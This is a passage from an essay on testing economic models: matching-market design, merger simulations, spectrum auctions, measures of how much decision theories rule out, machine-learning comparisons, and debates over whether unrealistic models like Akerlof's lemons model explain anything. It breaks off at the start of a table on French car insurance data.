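Roth compared eight British schemes. The two stable ones, in Cardiff and Edinburgh, survived. Four of the six unstable ones collapsed, including Newcastle's and an earlier scheme in Edinburgh, but those in Cambridge and at the London Hospital survived. This fits the theory, but the sample is small. If stability made no difference, both stable schemes would still have been among the four survivors about one time in five. Roth thought social pressure might deter private deals in Cambridge and at the London Hospital, the two smallest markets. That is plausible, but he proposed it after seeing the exceptions.

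*The Dynamics of Reorganization in Matching Markets* (John Kagel and Roth, 2000) therefore made the comparison in a laboratory. Six "firms" and six "workers" could match in any of three periods, but lost $2 for matching in the first or $1 for matching in the second. Subjects soon began to match early. The experimenters then introduced a clearinghouse in the last period, using either Newcastle's procedure or deferred acceptance. Early matching declined under deferred acceptance but remained common under Newcastle's procedure. Since the groups differed only in the procedure, this is good evidence that the procedure mattered, although a dozen students playing for about $15 a match may behave differently from doctors in Newcastle.

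When students complained in the 1990s that the American match favoured hospitals, its board asked Roth to redesign it. In *The Redesign of the Matching Market for American Physicians* (1999), he and Elliott Peranson explain that the simple theory leaves out couples who want two jobs in the same city, and that with couples a stable matching may not exist. They tested their new procedure on past years' lists and found a stable matching every time. They also found by computation that changing from offers by hospitals to applications by students would have affected only about one applicant in a thousand, which no theorem at the time had predicted.

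### Applicants who hide their preferences

When doctors make the applications, deferred acceptance gives them no reason to lie. A doctor loses nothing by listing an ambitious choice first, because her second choice will consider her on equal terms if the first rejects her. For doctors, telling the truth is thus a weakly dominant strategy, which means that no other list can ever give them a better result. (No stable procedure can guarantee this for doctors and hospitals alike.)

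Many people misreport their preferences anyway. In *An experimental investigation of preference misrepresentation in the residency match* (2018), Alex Rees-Jones and Samuel Skowronek gave 1,714 medical students a similar matching task for money, just after they had taken part in the real match. Although honesty was optimal, 23% misrepresented their preferences. Avinatan Hassidim, Assaf Romm and Ran Shorrer found a clearer case in Israel, where applicants to graduate programmes in psychology ranked each programme with funding and without it as separate options. Some ranked a programme without funding above the same programme with funding, although the money came with no obligations.

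Such mistakes are often harmless, because the programme would have rejected the applicant either way. But a match that is stable under the submitted lists may not be stable under people's true preferences. Designers can prove that a rule rewards honesty, but they still have to find out how many applicants understand that. This number matters most to economists who treat the lists as a record of preferences.

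### Prices after a merger

Regulators sometimes simulate a merger before deciding whether to allow it. An analyst estimates how demand for each product depends on its own price and its rivals' prices, then assumes that each firm sets its most profitable price given what the others charge. From this she infers the firms' costs. Finally, she puts the merging products under one owner in the model and solves for the new equilibrium prices.

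Suppose two airlines fly the same route, and the first sells

q₁ = 120 − 2p₁ + p₂

seats, with the same formula the other way round for the second. Both charge 60 and sell 60 seats. If the first airline raises its fare by 1, it gains 1 on each of its 60 seats but loses 2 passengers. For 60 to be its best price, these must balance, so 60 = 2(60 − c) and its cost per seat, c, is 30. After a merger, one of those two lost passengers moves to a plane with the same owner. The balance becomes 120 − p = p − 30, and the fare rises to 75.

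But the airlines may already have been coordinating their fares, in which case they counted only one lost passenger for each increase of 1. Then 60 = 60 − c, so the cost is 0 and the merger changes nothing. The fares, sales and demand are the same as in the account that predicts a 25% increase. Cost savings can also change the forecast. If the airlines were competing but the merger cut the cost from 30 to 10, the fare would rise only to 65.

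*Evaluating the Performance of Merger Simulation* (Peters 2006) compared predicted and actual fares after five US airline mergers in the 1980s. The standard simulations generally forecast poorly. For example, fares rose much more than predicted after Continental bought People Express. Peters traced much of the error to the supply side, meaning that costs changed or airlines did not compete as the model assumed.

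Later studies comparing merger simulations with actual prices had mixed results. Matthew Weinberg and Daniel Hosken (2013) found that simulations overestimated the price increase from a merger of breakfast-syrup brands and underestimated the increase from a motor-oil merger. In *Does Merger Simulation Work?* (2016), Jonas Björnerstedt and Frank Verboven studied a merger of Swedish painkiller makers, which then raised their prices by 40%. The simulation correctly predicted a large increase but did not correctly predict how much some rivals would raise their prices.

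Rivals' responses were also the problem when the American brewers Miller and Coors combined their operations in 2008. Nathan Miller and Weinberg (2017) found that prices jumped both at the new company and at its main competitor, Anheuser-Busch. They rejected the hypothesis that the market had moved from one competitive equilibrium to another, and estimated that prices were 6–8% higher than they would have been under competition. The weak point in these cases seems to be the assumption about how firms respond to one another, rather than the assumption that they want profits.

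### Whether to trust the model or the experiment

Joshua Angrist and Jörn-Steffen Pischke cite Peters's results in *The Credibility Revolution in Empirical Economics* (2010). They argue that economics became more reliable when researchers stopped relying on elaborate models and looked for good research designs, such as randomised trials, or natural experiments in which an accident of policy resembles random assignment. To learn how mergers affect prices, they would rather compare prices before and after real mergers with prices in similar markets without one. Readers can then see what the conclusion depends on, whereas in a simulation it may depend on an assumption about demand or competition that few readers can evaluate.

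Aviv Nevo and Michael Whinston replied the same year, in *Taking the Dogma out of Econometrics*, that a merger under review may not resemble any earlier one. Past mergers are also a biased sample, because regulators tend to block those they expect to be most harmful. Todd and Wolpin make a similar point about trials, which are usually too expensive to repeat with many versions of a policy. PROGRESA's trial tested only one schedule of payments for two years, so it cannot by itself show what would happen if the government doubled the subsidy.

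Angrist and Pischke respond by calling for more well-designed studies in more settings. That would help, but someone must still decide which earlier cases resemble the new one, and that decision is a causal assumption. Todd and Wolpin note that researchers who avoid structural models also need assumptions to extrapolate beyond the policies they have observed.

So the design-based side seems right about how to establish what a policy did, and the structural side about why a forecast needs a model. Their disagreement matters less when the model must first predict the results of an experiment. Frank Schorfheide and Kenneth Wolpin analysed a policymaker who hires two rival modellers, each of whom may adjust a model to fit the data they have. In their numerical example, the policymaker does best by showing the modellers data from only one group, treatment or control, and judging them on the other.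 This loses some precision because the modellers have less data, but it stops them from fitting their models to the data used to judge them.

### Who deserves credit for the spectrum auctions

In 1993 the US Congress authorised the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to auction licences for radio spectrum. A well-regarded theoretical design had already gone wrong in New Zealand, where the highest bidder won and paid the second-highest bid. In simple models, this rule makes it optimal to bid what a licence is worth. But few firms competed and the government set no minimum price, so one firm that bid NZ$100,000 paid NZ$6.

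The American auction had an additional difficulty because a licence for one region can be worth more to a company that also holds neighbouring ones. Paul Milgrom, Robert Wilson and Preston McAfee, who were advising telephone companies, proposed selling many licences at the same time over many rounds, so that bidders could change their plans as prices rose. Under an activity rule, bidders who held back in early rounds lost the right to bid later. The first large sale ended in March 1995 and raised about $7 billion.

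Game theorists often cite this as a triumph of their field. The philosopher Anna Alexandrova, in *Connecting Economic Models to the Real World* (2006), argues that it was not a direct application of a model. No one had solved for the equilibrium of an auction with so many linked licences, and the models that theorists could solve lacked important features of the real one. In theory, open bidding lets companies learn from each other's bids, so they can bid higher with less fear of overpaying, but it also makes collusion easier. The models did not show which effect would be larger. On her account, they suggested possible causes, and experiments helped establish whether those causes worked together under the actual rules.

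Many of those experiments took place in Charles Plott's laboratory at the California Institute of Technology, where subjects traded artificial licences under draft rules and tried out the software. Francesco Guala compares the auction to a machine in *Building Economic Machines* (2001). The effect of one rule can depend on all the others, so engineers have to test the whole design, and the auction will work only in an environment that suits it.

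This seems a fair division of credit, as long as it doesn't treat theory as unimportant. McAfee and John McMillan, who advised the FCC, wrote in 1996 that the most useful models had been simple ones that isolated a single effect. The activity rule, for example, came from theorists who had thought about why a bidder might wait. Without such ideas, the experimenters would have had far too many possible rules to test.

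The $7 billion is weak evidence for either side, because nobody sold the same licences under different rules. Later auctions gave better evidence about particular rules. In one that ended in 1997, U.S. West was competing with a smaller firm for a licence in Rochester, Minnesota, which the FCC had numbered 378. U.S. West began to outbid that firm in Iowa with bids ending in 378, such as $313,378, apparently to warn it off Rochester. Theorists already knew that open bidding could help firms collude, but they learned from this auction how firms would do it. In response, the FCC made bidders choose from a list of round amounts.

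## How much a model rules out and how well it carries over

Economists can rarely test a model against a new policy, so they usually judge it by how well it fits choices already recorded. A good fit means little if the model could have fitted any choices. Bronars checked for this problem with GARP by simulating shoppers. Game theorists have even more reason to check, because two of their best-known equilibrium concepts exclude almost nothing without further assumptions.

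### Equilibria that fit almost anything

A bidder at an auction knows what a painting is worth to her but not to her rivals. Theorists describe such games with Bayesian equilibrium, in which each player has beliefs about the others' private information, knows how a rival with any given information would act, and makes a best reply. In *The Scope of the Hypothesis of Bayesian Equilibrium*, John Ledyard (1986) concluded that if an economist knows neither the players' beliefs nor their attitudes to risk, Bayesian equilibrium rules out essentially only dominated strategies.

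Suppose two people submit sealed bids for a painting, and the higher bidder wins and pays what she bid. Ann values the painting at 100 and bids 40. An economist can make this a best reply by assuming Ann is almost certain that her rival's valuation will lead him to bid 39. Similar assumptions can explain a bid of 20 or 90. Only bids of 100 or more, which can never earn Ann a profit, would count against the theory.

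An experimenter can remove some of this freedom by drawing each bidder's value at random between 0 and 100 and telling both bidders how she did it. If they care only about their average profit, each bids half her value in equilibrium, so Ann's bid of 40 refutes the model. But if the economist can still choose the utility function, he can assign a profit of *m* the utility *m*ʳ. Each bidder then bids a share 1/(1 + r) of her value in equilibrium, so r = 1.5 explains a bid of 40 and r = 0.25 explains a bid of 80. To test whether the bidders are in equilibrium, the economist would also have to measure their attitudes to risk, for instance from their choices between lotteries.

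Philip Haile, Ali Hortaçsu and Grigory Kosenok (2008) proved an even broader result in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*. In quantal response equilibrium, players sometimes make mistakes. Theorists usually derive the model by adding a random shock to each action's payoff and letting each player take the action with the highest total. Haile and colleagues showed that the model, derived this way, can fit any pattern of play in any game, even if the shocks average zero.

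For example, suppose Top is worth 18 more to Row than Bottom, yet Row plays Bottom 90% of the time. If the shock to Bottom is +20 with 90% probability and −180 with 10% probability, it averages zero, but Bottom comes out ahead 90% of the time.

This explanation fails if the shocks to Top and Bottom must come from the same distribution, because Row must then play the better action more often. If the shocks keep the same distribution when the payoffs change, raising the expected payoff of Top can't make Row play it less. The logit version makes both assumptions, so data can contradict it, as they did in Goeree and Holt's matching pennies experiment.

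### The share of predictable behaviour that a model predicts

Most models lie somewhere between excluding nothing and excluding nearly everything, so economists have looked for ways to measure how much a model gets right and how much it rules out. Many have used the same experiment, in which Bruhin and colleagues asked 179 people in Zurich for their certainty equivalents of 25 lotteries, meaning the sure amount they considered as good as each lottery. One of the lotteries, described in Einsiedler's *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* (2026), paid 20 francs with a 95% chance and otherwise nothing. The answers averaged 15.16 francs but ranged from 1 to 20. A model that uses only the prizes and the odds makes the same prediction for everyone, so it can't avoid some error.

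Completeness takes this into account. It is the share of the avoidable error that a model avoids:

completeness = (baseline error − model error) / (baseline error − lowest achievable error)

Fudenberg, Gao and Liang (2020), in *How Flexible is that Functional Form?*, calculate it for prospect theory. Their naive baseline predicts that people value each lottery at its average payout, which gives a mean squared error of 98.32. For the lowest achievable error they use a table of the average answer to each lottery, which gives 61.87. Prospect theory gives 63.75. (All three figures come from predicting answers that the researchers had held back when fitting.) Its completeness is therefore

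(98.32 − 63.75) / (98.32 − 61.87) = 34.57 / 36.45 = 0.95

Liang (2025) explains in *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* that the denominator helps show whether a model predicts badly because its formula is wrong or because its inputs don't contain enough information. If the model's completeness is close to 1, a better formula with the same inputs won't help much, and researchers should measure something new, such as how the experimenter presented the lottery.

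A table of averages works only when many people have answered each question, which is rare outside the laboratory. Otherwise, researchers use a flexible machine-learning algorithm to approximate the best possible predictor. Liang lists several settings in which economic models come close to that standard, including choices between simple gambles and the average rate of cooperation in repeated prisoner's dilemmas.

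The completeness score depends on the baseline. Fudenberg and colleagues calculate a completeness of only 0.18 for expected utility with one parameter. Einsiedler gives it 0.62, mostly because she uses a worse baseline, the midpoint between the two prizes. On her scale, predicting the average payout already scores 0.49.

### Fitting people who don't exist

A completeness of 0.95 could mean that prospect theory is right about gambles, or that it is flexible enough to imitate almost any set of answers. To find out, Fudenberg and colleagues fit it to invented data. A computer draws a random certainty equivalent for each lottery, subject to two conditions. Each answer must lie between the lottery's prizes, and a lottery with better prizes or better odds must never get a lower value. The researchers then find the version of the model that comes closest to these answers and compute

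distance from the model to the invented answers / distance from the baseline to the invented answers

A model's restrictiveness is the average of this ratio over many invented data sets. A model that fits everything scores 0, and one that never improves on the baseline scores 1.

Prospect theory scored 0.29 over 100 invented data sets, which means it removed 71% of the baseline's error on them, compared with 95% for the people in Zurich. It therefore captures something about real behaviour, but much less than one would infer from the 95% alone. Einsiedler reports that in a later version of the paper, the scores of several variants of prospect theory and a rival theory start at 0.28.

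When the lotteries had three possible prizes instead of two, the score rose to 0.50, probably because prospect theory has to reuse the same weighting curve, w. With two prizes, the better one gets the weight w(p), where p is its probability, and the other gets the rest. With three, the best prize gets w(p₁) and the middle one gets w(p₁ + p₂) − w(p₁), where p₁ and p₂ are their probabilities. The curve that fits people's views of the best prize therefore also determines the weight on the middle one, and the invented people don't follow that link.

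The same exercise shows which parts of the theory are useful:

| Version of prospect theory | Free parameters | Completeness | Restrictiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curved utility and full probability weighting | 3 | 0.95 | 0.29 |
| Full probability weighting only | 2 | 0.91 | 0.49 |
| Curved utility and simpler weighting | 2 | 0.84 | 0.43 |
| Curved utility only (expected utility) | 1 | 0.18 | 0.81 |

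Dropping the curvature of utility lowers completeness by four points and makes the model much more restrictive, so Fudenberg and colleagues conclude that probability weighting is the more useful part. Expected utility rules out a lot of possible behavior, including much of what people in Zurich did.

Restrictiveness also depends on what the analyst considers conceivable. Small changes in how the computer drew the invented answers made the full model's score vary from 0.17 to 0.41, though even 0.41 is far below the score for expected utility.

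Models of play in games did better. Fudenberg and colleagues tested the cognitive hierarchy model on 466 games with three actions per player. This model is related to the level-k model and assumes that players expect a mixture of less sophisticated opponents. It fitted most of the invented behaviour badly and the real behaviour much better. A simpler model, in which everyone makes a noisy best reply as if their opponent picked at random, fitted real play even better and was even more restrictive.

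### Why counting parameters isn't enough

*Theory as Data Compression* (Cueva, 2026) shows that the common shortcut of penalising a model for each free parameter can go badly wrong. Cueva compares two theories with two parameters each. The first is a version of expected utility, with one parameter for the curvature of utility and one for the person's existing wealth. In the second, utility is a straight line and both parameters shape the weighting of probabilities. Cueva then simulates people who follow one theory or the other, with some noise in their answers.

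When the simulated people followed expected utility, two standard criteria that penalise only the number of parameters picked the right theory 48% of the time, no better than chance. Curvature and wealth both affect how cautious a person is, so their effects partly overlap. The weighting parameters have more distinct effects, so the rival theory can fit the choices of noisy expected-utility maximisers better than expected utility can. When Cueva penalised each theory according to how well it could fit all possible data sets, he recovered the right one 99% of the time in both cases.

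Flexibility also depends on the experiment. If all the prizes are similar, changing the curvature of utility hardly alters the predictions, so a theory that relies on curvature can fit few patterns of choice. With a wider range of prizes, the same theory becomes more flexible. A restrictiveness score therefore applies only to the model and the set of questions used to compute it.

### Parameters from earlier studies

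Even a restrictive model has an advantage when researchers fit its parameters to the data. To remove this advantage, Einsiedler summarizes earlier findings about each theory's parameters in a probability distribution. She draws 1,000 sets of values from it, predicts the Zurich answers with each set and averages the errors. The table compares the resulting completeness with that of the fitted theory.

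| | Fitted to the Zurich data | Parameters from earlier research | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Prospect theory** | 0.97 | 0.64 | 66% |
| **Expected utility** | 0.62 | 0.52 | 85% |
| **Disappointment aversion** | 0.63 | 0.02 | 3% |

Disappointment aversion is a theory in which people give extra weight to results that fall short of what the lottery was worth to them. It fits the Zurich data barely better than expected utility, the special case without that extra weight, so the data offer little support for the amount of disappointment aversion that Einsiedler assumed based on earlier studies. The 3% is also imprecise, because the standard error of the 0.02 is 0.136.

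When parameters are taken from elsewhere, expected utility keeps the largest share of its completeness, but prospect theory still predicts better. That is more impressive than prospect theory's completeness of 0.97, although the test isn't fully independent, because its parameters come mainly from a meta-analysis of 812 estimates in 166 papers, including the one by Bruhin and colleagues.

The method scores each random draw separately, which lowers the average score when studies disagree. For example, when Einsiedler drew prospect theory's parameters evenly from the whole range she allowed, the average score was −0.50, worse than guessing the midpoint. But the average of those predictions scored 0.81. An economist making one forecast would presumably use something like the average prediction, so the 66% probably understates how well the literature could have predicted the Zurich answers.

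On Einsiedler's own scale of restrictiveness, prospect theory's formula scores 0.14 alone and 0.96 with the parameter values that economists have come to expect from the literature. Most of what the theory rules out therefore depends on those values, so it matters whether they stay the same when people face a different kind of choice.

### Thousands of gambles and games

The Zurich experiment used only 25 lotteries. Joshua Peterson and colleagues (2021), in *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*, collected choices from roughly 10,000 pairs of gambles. They trained neural networks under different constraints. One network had to follow expected utility but could use a utility function of any shape. Another had to follow the form of prospect theory, with the same freedom. The least constrained network could let the value of a gamble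 depend on the alternative.

Given enough data, the least constrained network predicted best, so theories that value each gamble separately were missing some predictable patterns in people's choices. Peterson and colleagues then built a model that was easier to interpret, in which people use different utility and weighting functions for different problems, and it predicted nearly as well. This is compatible with prospect theory's completeness of 0.95, because completeness is relative to a set of questions, and 25 similar lotteries contain fewer patterns for a theory to miss than 10,000 varied choices do.

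However, a network may also learn regularities specific to one group of participants. Thomas and colleagues (2024), in *Modelling dataset bias in machine-learned theories of economic decision-making*, compared these online choices with laboratory data. The online participants chose more randomly, even when one gamble was plainly better than the other. Thomas and colleagues attributed this to extra noise in the online decisions. When they added such noise to a network trained on laboratory data, it predicted the online choices much better.

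In *Predicting and Understanding Initial Play*, Drew Fudenberg and Annie Liang (2019) used an algorithm to improve a theory of how people play games. They looked at games where the algorithm predicted people's choices correctly and the best economic model, level-1 play, did not. The failures suggested that players dislike risk, and adding one parameter for this improved the model's predictions. Fudenberg and Liang then had a computer generate new games in which the improved model was likely to fail, and recruited people to play them. The results led to a hybrid model that predicted choices better still by using a decision tree to pick one of two economic models for each game.

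Games designed to break a model test it much harder than games chosen because experimenters find them interesting. They can show where the model stops working, but a researcher who patches it after each failure needs new games to test the latest patch.

Jian-Qiao Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision-making with machine learning*, analysed more than 90,000 decisions in over 2,400 computer-generated games. A neural network predicted the choices better than the leading theories did. By modifying the network, they found that how well people respond to their opponents and how far they reason about them depend on the game's complexity. If so, the shares of level-1 and level-2 players that fit one game aren't structural parameters for every change to it. They may stay the same when one payoff changes, as they did in Goeree and Holt's matching pennies,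 but not when the game becomes harder to understand.

### Predicting answers from a new group

All these comparisons train and test a model on the same kind of data. In *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models*, Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues (2023) tested how well models predict when the data change. They gathered certainty equivalents from 44 groups of subjects in 14 papers, fitted each model to one group, and used it with the same parameters to predict the answers of another.

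Within a single group, flexible algorithms were slightly more accurate than expected utility and prospect theory. Both algorithms tested had lower errors than both theories in 38 of the 44 groups. On average, prospect theory's error was 6% larger than that of a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees.

The economic models did better when fitted to one group and tested on another. Andrews and colleagues divided each model's error by the lowest error that any of their methods achieved when fitted directly to the new group. For the middle 90% of pairs of groups, this ratio ran from 1.02 to 2.62 for prospect theory and from 1.02 to 6.42 for the random forest. The random forest was often about as good as prospect theory but sometimes far worse.

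Algorithms such as the random forest transfer less well than the economic models when the lotteries change, because they then have to extrapolate. Learning the quirks of one group doesn't explain the difference. Thirty of the groups came from a single study in different countries, and in nearly all of them people valued the same 27 lotteries. For these groups, the algorithms and the economic models had practically the same transfer errors.

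An example from the paper shows why. Suppose we fit two models to a single lottery, an even chance of 10 or nothing, which people value at 3. A simple decision tree learns to predict 3, and expected utility fits equally well with a suitably curved utility function. If a new group values the same lottery at 4, both models are off by 1. But suppose a new lottery pays 20 with a 10% chance and 10 otherwise, and people value it at 11. Expected utility predicts just under 11, while the tree still predicts 3, although nobody could receive less than 10.

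The data show the same pattern. In three of the groups, the odds varied but the prizes did not. Andrews and colleagues fitted a simple rule to the results. It predicts that a random forest trained on one of these three groups will have 5.47 times prospect theory's error on other groups, compared with 1.43 times for a forest trained on any other group. The algorithms also narrowed the gap somewhat when trained on three groups at a time instead of one.

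### Whether successful transfer reveals causes

Economic models might carry over to new lotteries because they describe what causes people's answers. This is partly right, because the experimenters decided which lotteries their subjects saw. Cautious people couldn't choose different lotteries from bold ones, so a model that predicts the answers to new lotteries also predicts the effect of intervening on the prizes and odds.

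But a model can predict that effect without describing how people arrive at their answers. Suppose the decision tree in the example instead predicts how far up the range of prizes the answer will be. In the first lottery, 3 is 30% of the way from 0 to 10, so the tree predicts 13 for the new lottery, and its error falls from 8 to 2. The tree still contains no preferences or beliefs. It improves because of one sensible restriction, that people's answers move with the prizes on offer.

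Prospect theory without curved utility, which had a completeness of 0.91, is much like this improved tree. It values a lottery at

worse prize + w(p) × (better prize − worse prize)

where p is the chance of the better prize. A person might fit this formula because she misjudges the odds. Or she might start from the worse prize and move up by a fraction of the gap that feels about right for those odds. If she gives the same answers either way, both accounts will transfer equally well to any new set of lotteries. An experimenter could try to separate them by showing the better prize first. That might raise the answers of someone who adjusts from a starting point, but it shouldn't affect someone who simply misjudges the odds.

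A model can even transfer perfectly when it is wrong about the effect of an intervention. The baker in an earlier example sold more loaves at the higher price because she raised her price on market days. If bakers in 44 similar towns do the same, a forecaster can fit a model of price and sales in one town and use it to predict sales accurately in the others. The model will fail in every town once the councils fix the price.

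Transfer is therefore evidence about causes only if the settings differ in the way that matters for the question. The groups studied by Andrews and colleagues differed in their members and their lotteries, so prospect theory's success is a good reason to trust it for new lotteries of the same simple kind. That success is a much weaker reason to trust the theory about an insurance reform, which would also change who explains the options to people and how often they have to choose.

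Andrews and colleagues acknowledge that their basic method doesn't suit policy changes, because it assumes that the old and new settings are drawn at random from the same pool. They suggest using pairs of settings, before and after a change, instead. For example, if many cities had each changed a tax, an economist could fit the model to each city's data from before the change, test it on the data from afterwards, and use the record of errors to judge how far to trust the next forecast. The policy forecasts in the previous section fall well short of such a record, because most concern a single policy and hardly any two use the same model.

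## What unrealistic models can explain

The tests in the last two sections work only for models that predict something researchers can measure, and many of the best-known models in economics don't. Their inventors make up a simple market, prove something about it, and then discuss real markets that seem to behave similarly, without fitting the model to data. Economists still say these models explain things. George Akerlof shared the 2001 Nobel prize in economics for work that began with such a model, and the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2001) credited the winners with methods that economists had used to explain many social and economic institutions.

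### A market in which nobody trades

*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) offers an explanation of why a car loses so much of its price as soon as it leaves the showroom. Owners find out whether their car is a bad one (a "lemon"), but buyers can't tell. Good and bad used cars must therefore sell at the same price, so owners of good cars prefer to keep them.

In his main model, the quality q of the cars is spread evenly from 0 to 2. An owner values a car at q and a buyer values it at 1.5q, so every sale could benefit both. Buyers know only the average quality of the cars on sale. At a price p of up to 2, owners offer only cars with a quality of p or less. These have an average quality of p/2, so on average they are worth

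1.5 × p/2 = 0.75p

to a buyer, who will not pay p for them. If the price is 1, for example, the cars on sale are worth 0.75 on average. If buyers offer 0.75 instead, the owners of all cars better than that withdraw them, and the rest are worth only about 0.56. Prices above 2 don't help, because the average of all the cars is worth only 1.5 to a buyer. No car is sold at any price.

The average car is worth 1 to an owner and 1.5 to a buyer, so if the owners know no more than the buyers, they can trade at a price in between. Akerlof changes only what the owners know, so within the model their extra knowledge causes trade to collapse.

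Akerlof then applied the idea to health insurance for older people, among other things. If an insurer raises its premium, the healthiest customers are the first to leave, which raises the average cost of insuring the rest. Economists call this adverse selection. He cites a 1956 American survey in which 63% of people aged 45 to 54 had hospital insurance, but only 31% of those over 65 did.

Other figures from the same survey fit less well. Among men over 65, average medical expenses were $70 for the insured and $80 for the uninsured. If the sickest men had been the most eager to buy insurance and had been able to get it, the insured should have had the higher expenses. Akerlof suspects that insurers were wary of older applicants. That is plausible, but if it is right, insurers must have known something about who was likely to be ill.

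Sugden (2000), in *Credible Worlds*, admires Akerlof's paper but finds its reasoning puzzling. Akerlof gives no evidence that owners of nearly new cars know much more than buyers, and his result is too strong, since people do sell used cars. He also treats guarantees, brand names and doctors' licences as institutions that arise to counteract the problem, so markets count in the model's favour whether or not they resemble it.

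### The explanation paradox

The philosopher Julian Reiss (2012), in *The Explanation Paradox*, sets out three statements that cannot all be true:

- economic models are false;
- economic models nevertheless explain;
- only true accounts can explain.

Reiss finds each of the three claims plausible and thinks none of the usual attempts to resolve the conflict between them succeeds. Most accounts of models like Akerlof's reject one of the claims.

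Uskali Mäki denies that such models are simply false. In Sugden's description of Mäki's view, an economist isolates one factor in thought, much as an experimenter isolates it in a laboratory by keeping other influences out. The assumptions that keep those influences out may be false, as long as the assumptions about how the isolated factor works are true. On this reading, Akerlof leaves out guarantees and mechanics to show what a difference in knowledge does by itself.

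This is a good account of why the model has no guarantees. But just keeping influences out of a real market would not make it resemble the rest of the model. Buyers would still have to value every car at exactly 50% more than its owner does, and a car's quality would have to be a single number. Sugden adds that if Akerlof's claim covered only markets that meet all his assumptions, it would be a theorem and not a claim about any real market.

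Nancy Cartwright raises a related worry in *The Vanity of Rigour in Economics*. Galileo could learn about gravity by rolling balls down smooth slopes because this removed disturbances. Economists have few general principles to reason from, so they must add much more structure to a model to get a definite result, and the result may depend on what they added.

Other philosophers deny that the models explain anything. In *It's Just a Feeling*, Anna Alexandrova and Robert Northcott (2013) argue that economists mistake a sense of insight for an explanation, though a model can still suggest hypotheses to test. Another reply is that an account can explain without being true, perhaps by bringing many different phenomena under one pattern. Akerlof did this with used cars, insurance and village moneylenders. But a false account can also cover many cases, and a government that relied on one to reform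 any of those markets would probably not get the results it wanted.

The paradox looks less serious if the explanation is the causal claim a model suggests rather than the model itself. Owners in a real town could keep good used cars off the market because buyers can't recognise them, even though no town matches Akerlof's assumptions. It is still hard to say how a proof about an imaginary market could give anyone a reason to believe such a claim.

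### Which assumptions matter

One way to answer Cartwright is to change a model's assumptions and see whether the result still holds, which philosophers call robustness analysis. The table does this for Akerlof's model, assuming that buyers have plenty of money and bid the price up to what the average car on sale is worth to them.

| Change to the model | Share of cars sold |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
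| The worst car has a quality of 0.5 instead of 0 | 67% |
| Only four-fifths of owners know their car's quality | 60% |
| Only half of owners know their car's quality | 82% |
| Buyers value a car at 2.5q instead of 1.5q | 100% |
| Owners can prove their car's quality at no cost | 100% |

In the second row, the price settles at 1.5. Owners then sell cars with qualities from 0.5 to 1.5, which have an average quality of 1 and so are worth 1.5 to buyers. The best third of the cars stay off the market. In the last row, the owner of the best car proves its quality and sells it for up to 3. That lowers the average quality of the unproven cars, so the owner of the next-best car does the same, and so on.

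Cartwright's worry is therefore justified for Akerlof's most striking result. Trade stops completely only because the worst car is worthless, buyers value cars less than twice as much as owners do, and more than four-fifths of owners know what they have. The milder conclusion that the best cars tend to stay off the market holds under more of the changes. It also explains the price of nearly new cars better, since there can't be a price without some trade. But it fails in the last two rows, so it isn't true of every market in which sellers know more than buyers.

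Some assumptions hardly affect a model's result. To simplify the algebra, Akerlof assumed that traders don't mind risk. If buyers disliked risk, they would offer even less for a car of unknown quality, and there would still be no trade. Sugden thinks most of Akerlof's simplifications are harmless in this way, and that economists develop a feel for which assumptions a result depends on.

However, robustness analysis only compares models with other models. In every row of the table, buyers are assumed to judge the average quality of the cars on sale correctly. If real buyers are too trusting, owners could sell far more lemons than the table predicts, and varying the other assumptions would not reveal the error.

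### Reasoning from an imaginary market to a real one

Sugden argues that we learn from a model by induction, as we do from real cases. Someone who has seen racial segregation in Baltimore, Philadelphia and Detroit will expect to find it in Cleveland, because the cities are alike. He suggests that an imaginary market can serve as another case if it is credible, meaning that it could exist given what we know about how the world works. A realistic novel is credible in the same sense, although none of its events happened. The assumptions of a credible model must also fit together. A model in which people are brilliant at one task and hopeless at another, only to produce the desired result, is like a novel with an inconsistent character.

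Sugden distinguishes three inferences from Akerlof's model. An economist who knows that sellers in some market are better informed than buyers and that good products are scarce there may infer that the first causes the second. One who knows only that the sellers are better informed may predict that good products will be scarce, and one who sees only the scarcity may suspect that the sellers know more than the buyers. All three inferences go beyond what the model proves, and Sugden admits that nobody has justified induction in general.

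Economists take Akerlof's model seriously because it is credible, but credibility is weak evidence of the size of an effect. It is easy to imagine both a market ruined by lemons and one where they hardly matter.

In *Economic Theories and Their Dueling Interpretations*, Gilboa, Postlewaite and colleagues (2022) also compare models with cases, but they expect less from any one model. They argue that economists often treat a model as an analogy rather than a general rule. Someone predicting how people would play the ultimatum game for millions of dollars, for example, can ask whether that situation is more like the theorist's calculation or the experiments for small sums. Experiments can't refute an analogy as they can a rule, so this view describes well how calmly economists react to evidence against their models. But it leaves the reader to judge which case is most similar, which is the hardest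 step, and Gilboa and colleagues acknowledge that economic papers rarely offer guidance on it.

Gilboa and colleagues describe another use for models, testing whether something is possible. An architect may build a scale model of a town square to see whether the buildings would fit. Similarly, a theorist may want to know whether a market of rational traders could fail, without claiming that any real market has failed for that reason. Gilboa and colleagues suggest that Akerlof's paper can be read as a critique of the belief that markets with many traders should be efficient. One imaginary market is enough to show that efficiency doesn't follow from the traders' rationality. The proof needs no data, but it gives no reason to think that the problem is common. They also remark that an economist who first presents a model as a description may retreat to calling it an exercise in front of a hostile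 audience.

Ariel Rubinstein makes the most modest claim for unrealistic models. In *Dilemmas of an Economic Theorist* (2006), he compares models to fables, which are simple and unrealistic but can still have a moral for real life. The moral of Akerlof's model might be to ask what the seller knows. That is sound advice, but an insurance regulator can't use it to determine whether a particular company's customers know more than the company does.

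### French drivers

Eric Bond (1982), in *A Direct Test of the "Lemons" Model*, found that pickup trucks bought used needed no more maintenance than trucks of similar age and mileage that were still with their first owner. Insurance is easier to study because companies keep records of what each customer bought and what happened afterwards.

If drivers know more about their own risk than the insurer does, the riskier ones should buy more cover. Among drivers who look the same to the insurer, those with more cover should therefore have more accidents. Pierre-André Chiappori and Bernard Salanié tested this in 2000 on a 1989 survey of French car insurance. Maliar and Salanié (2024) used the same data in *Testing for Asymmetric Information in Insurance with Deep Learning*. The data describe 6,333 drivers who had held a licence for no more than a year. Some had only the compulsory insurance against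 harm to others, while the rest had comprehensive cover, which also pays for damage they cause to their own car.

| | No at-fault claim | At least one at-fault claim |
|---|---|---|
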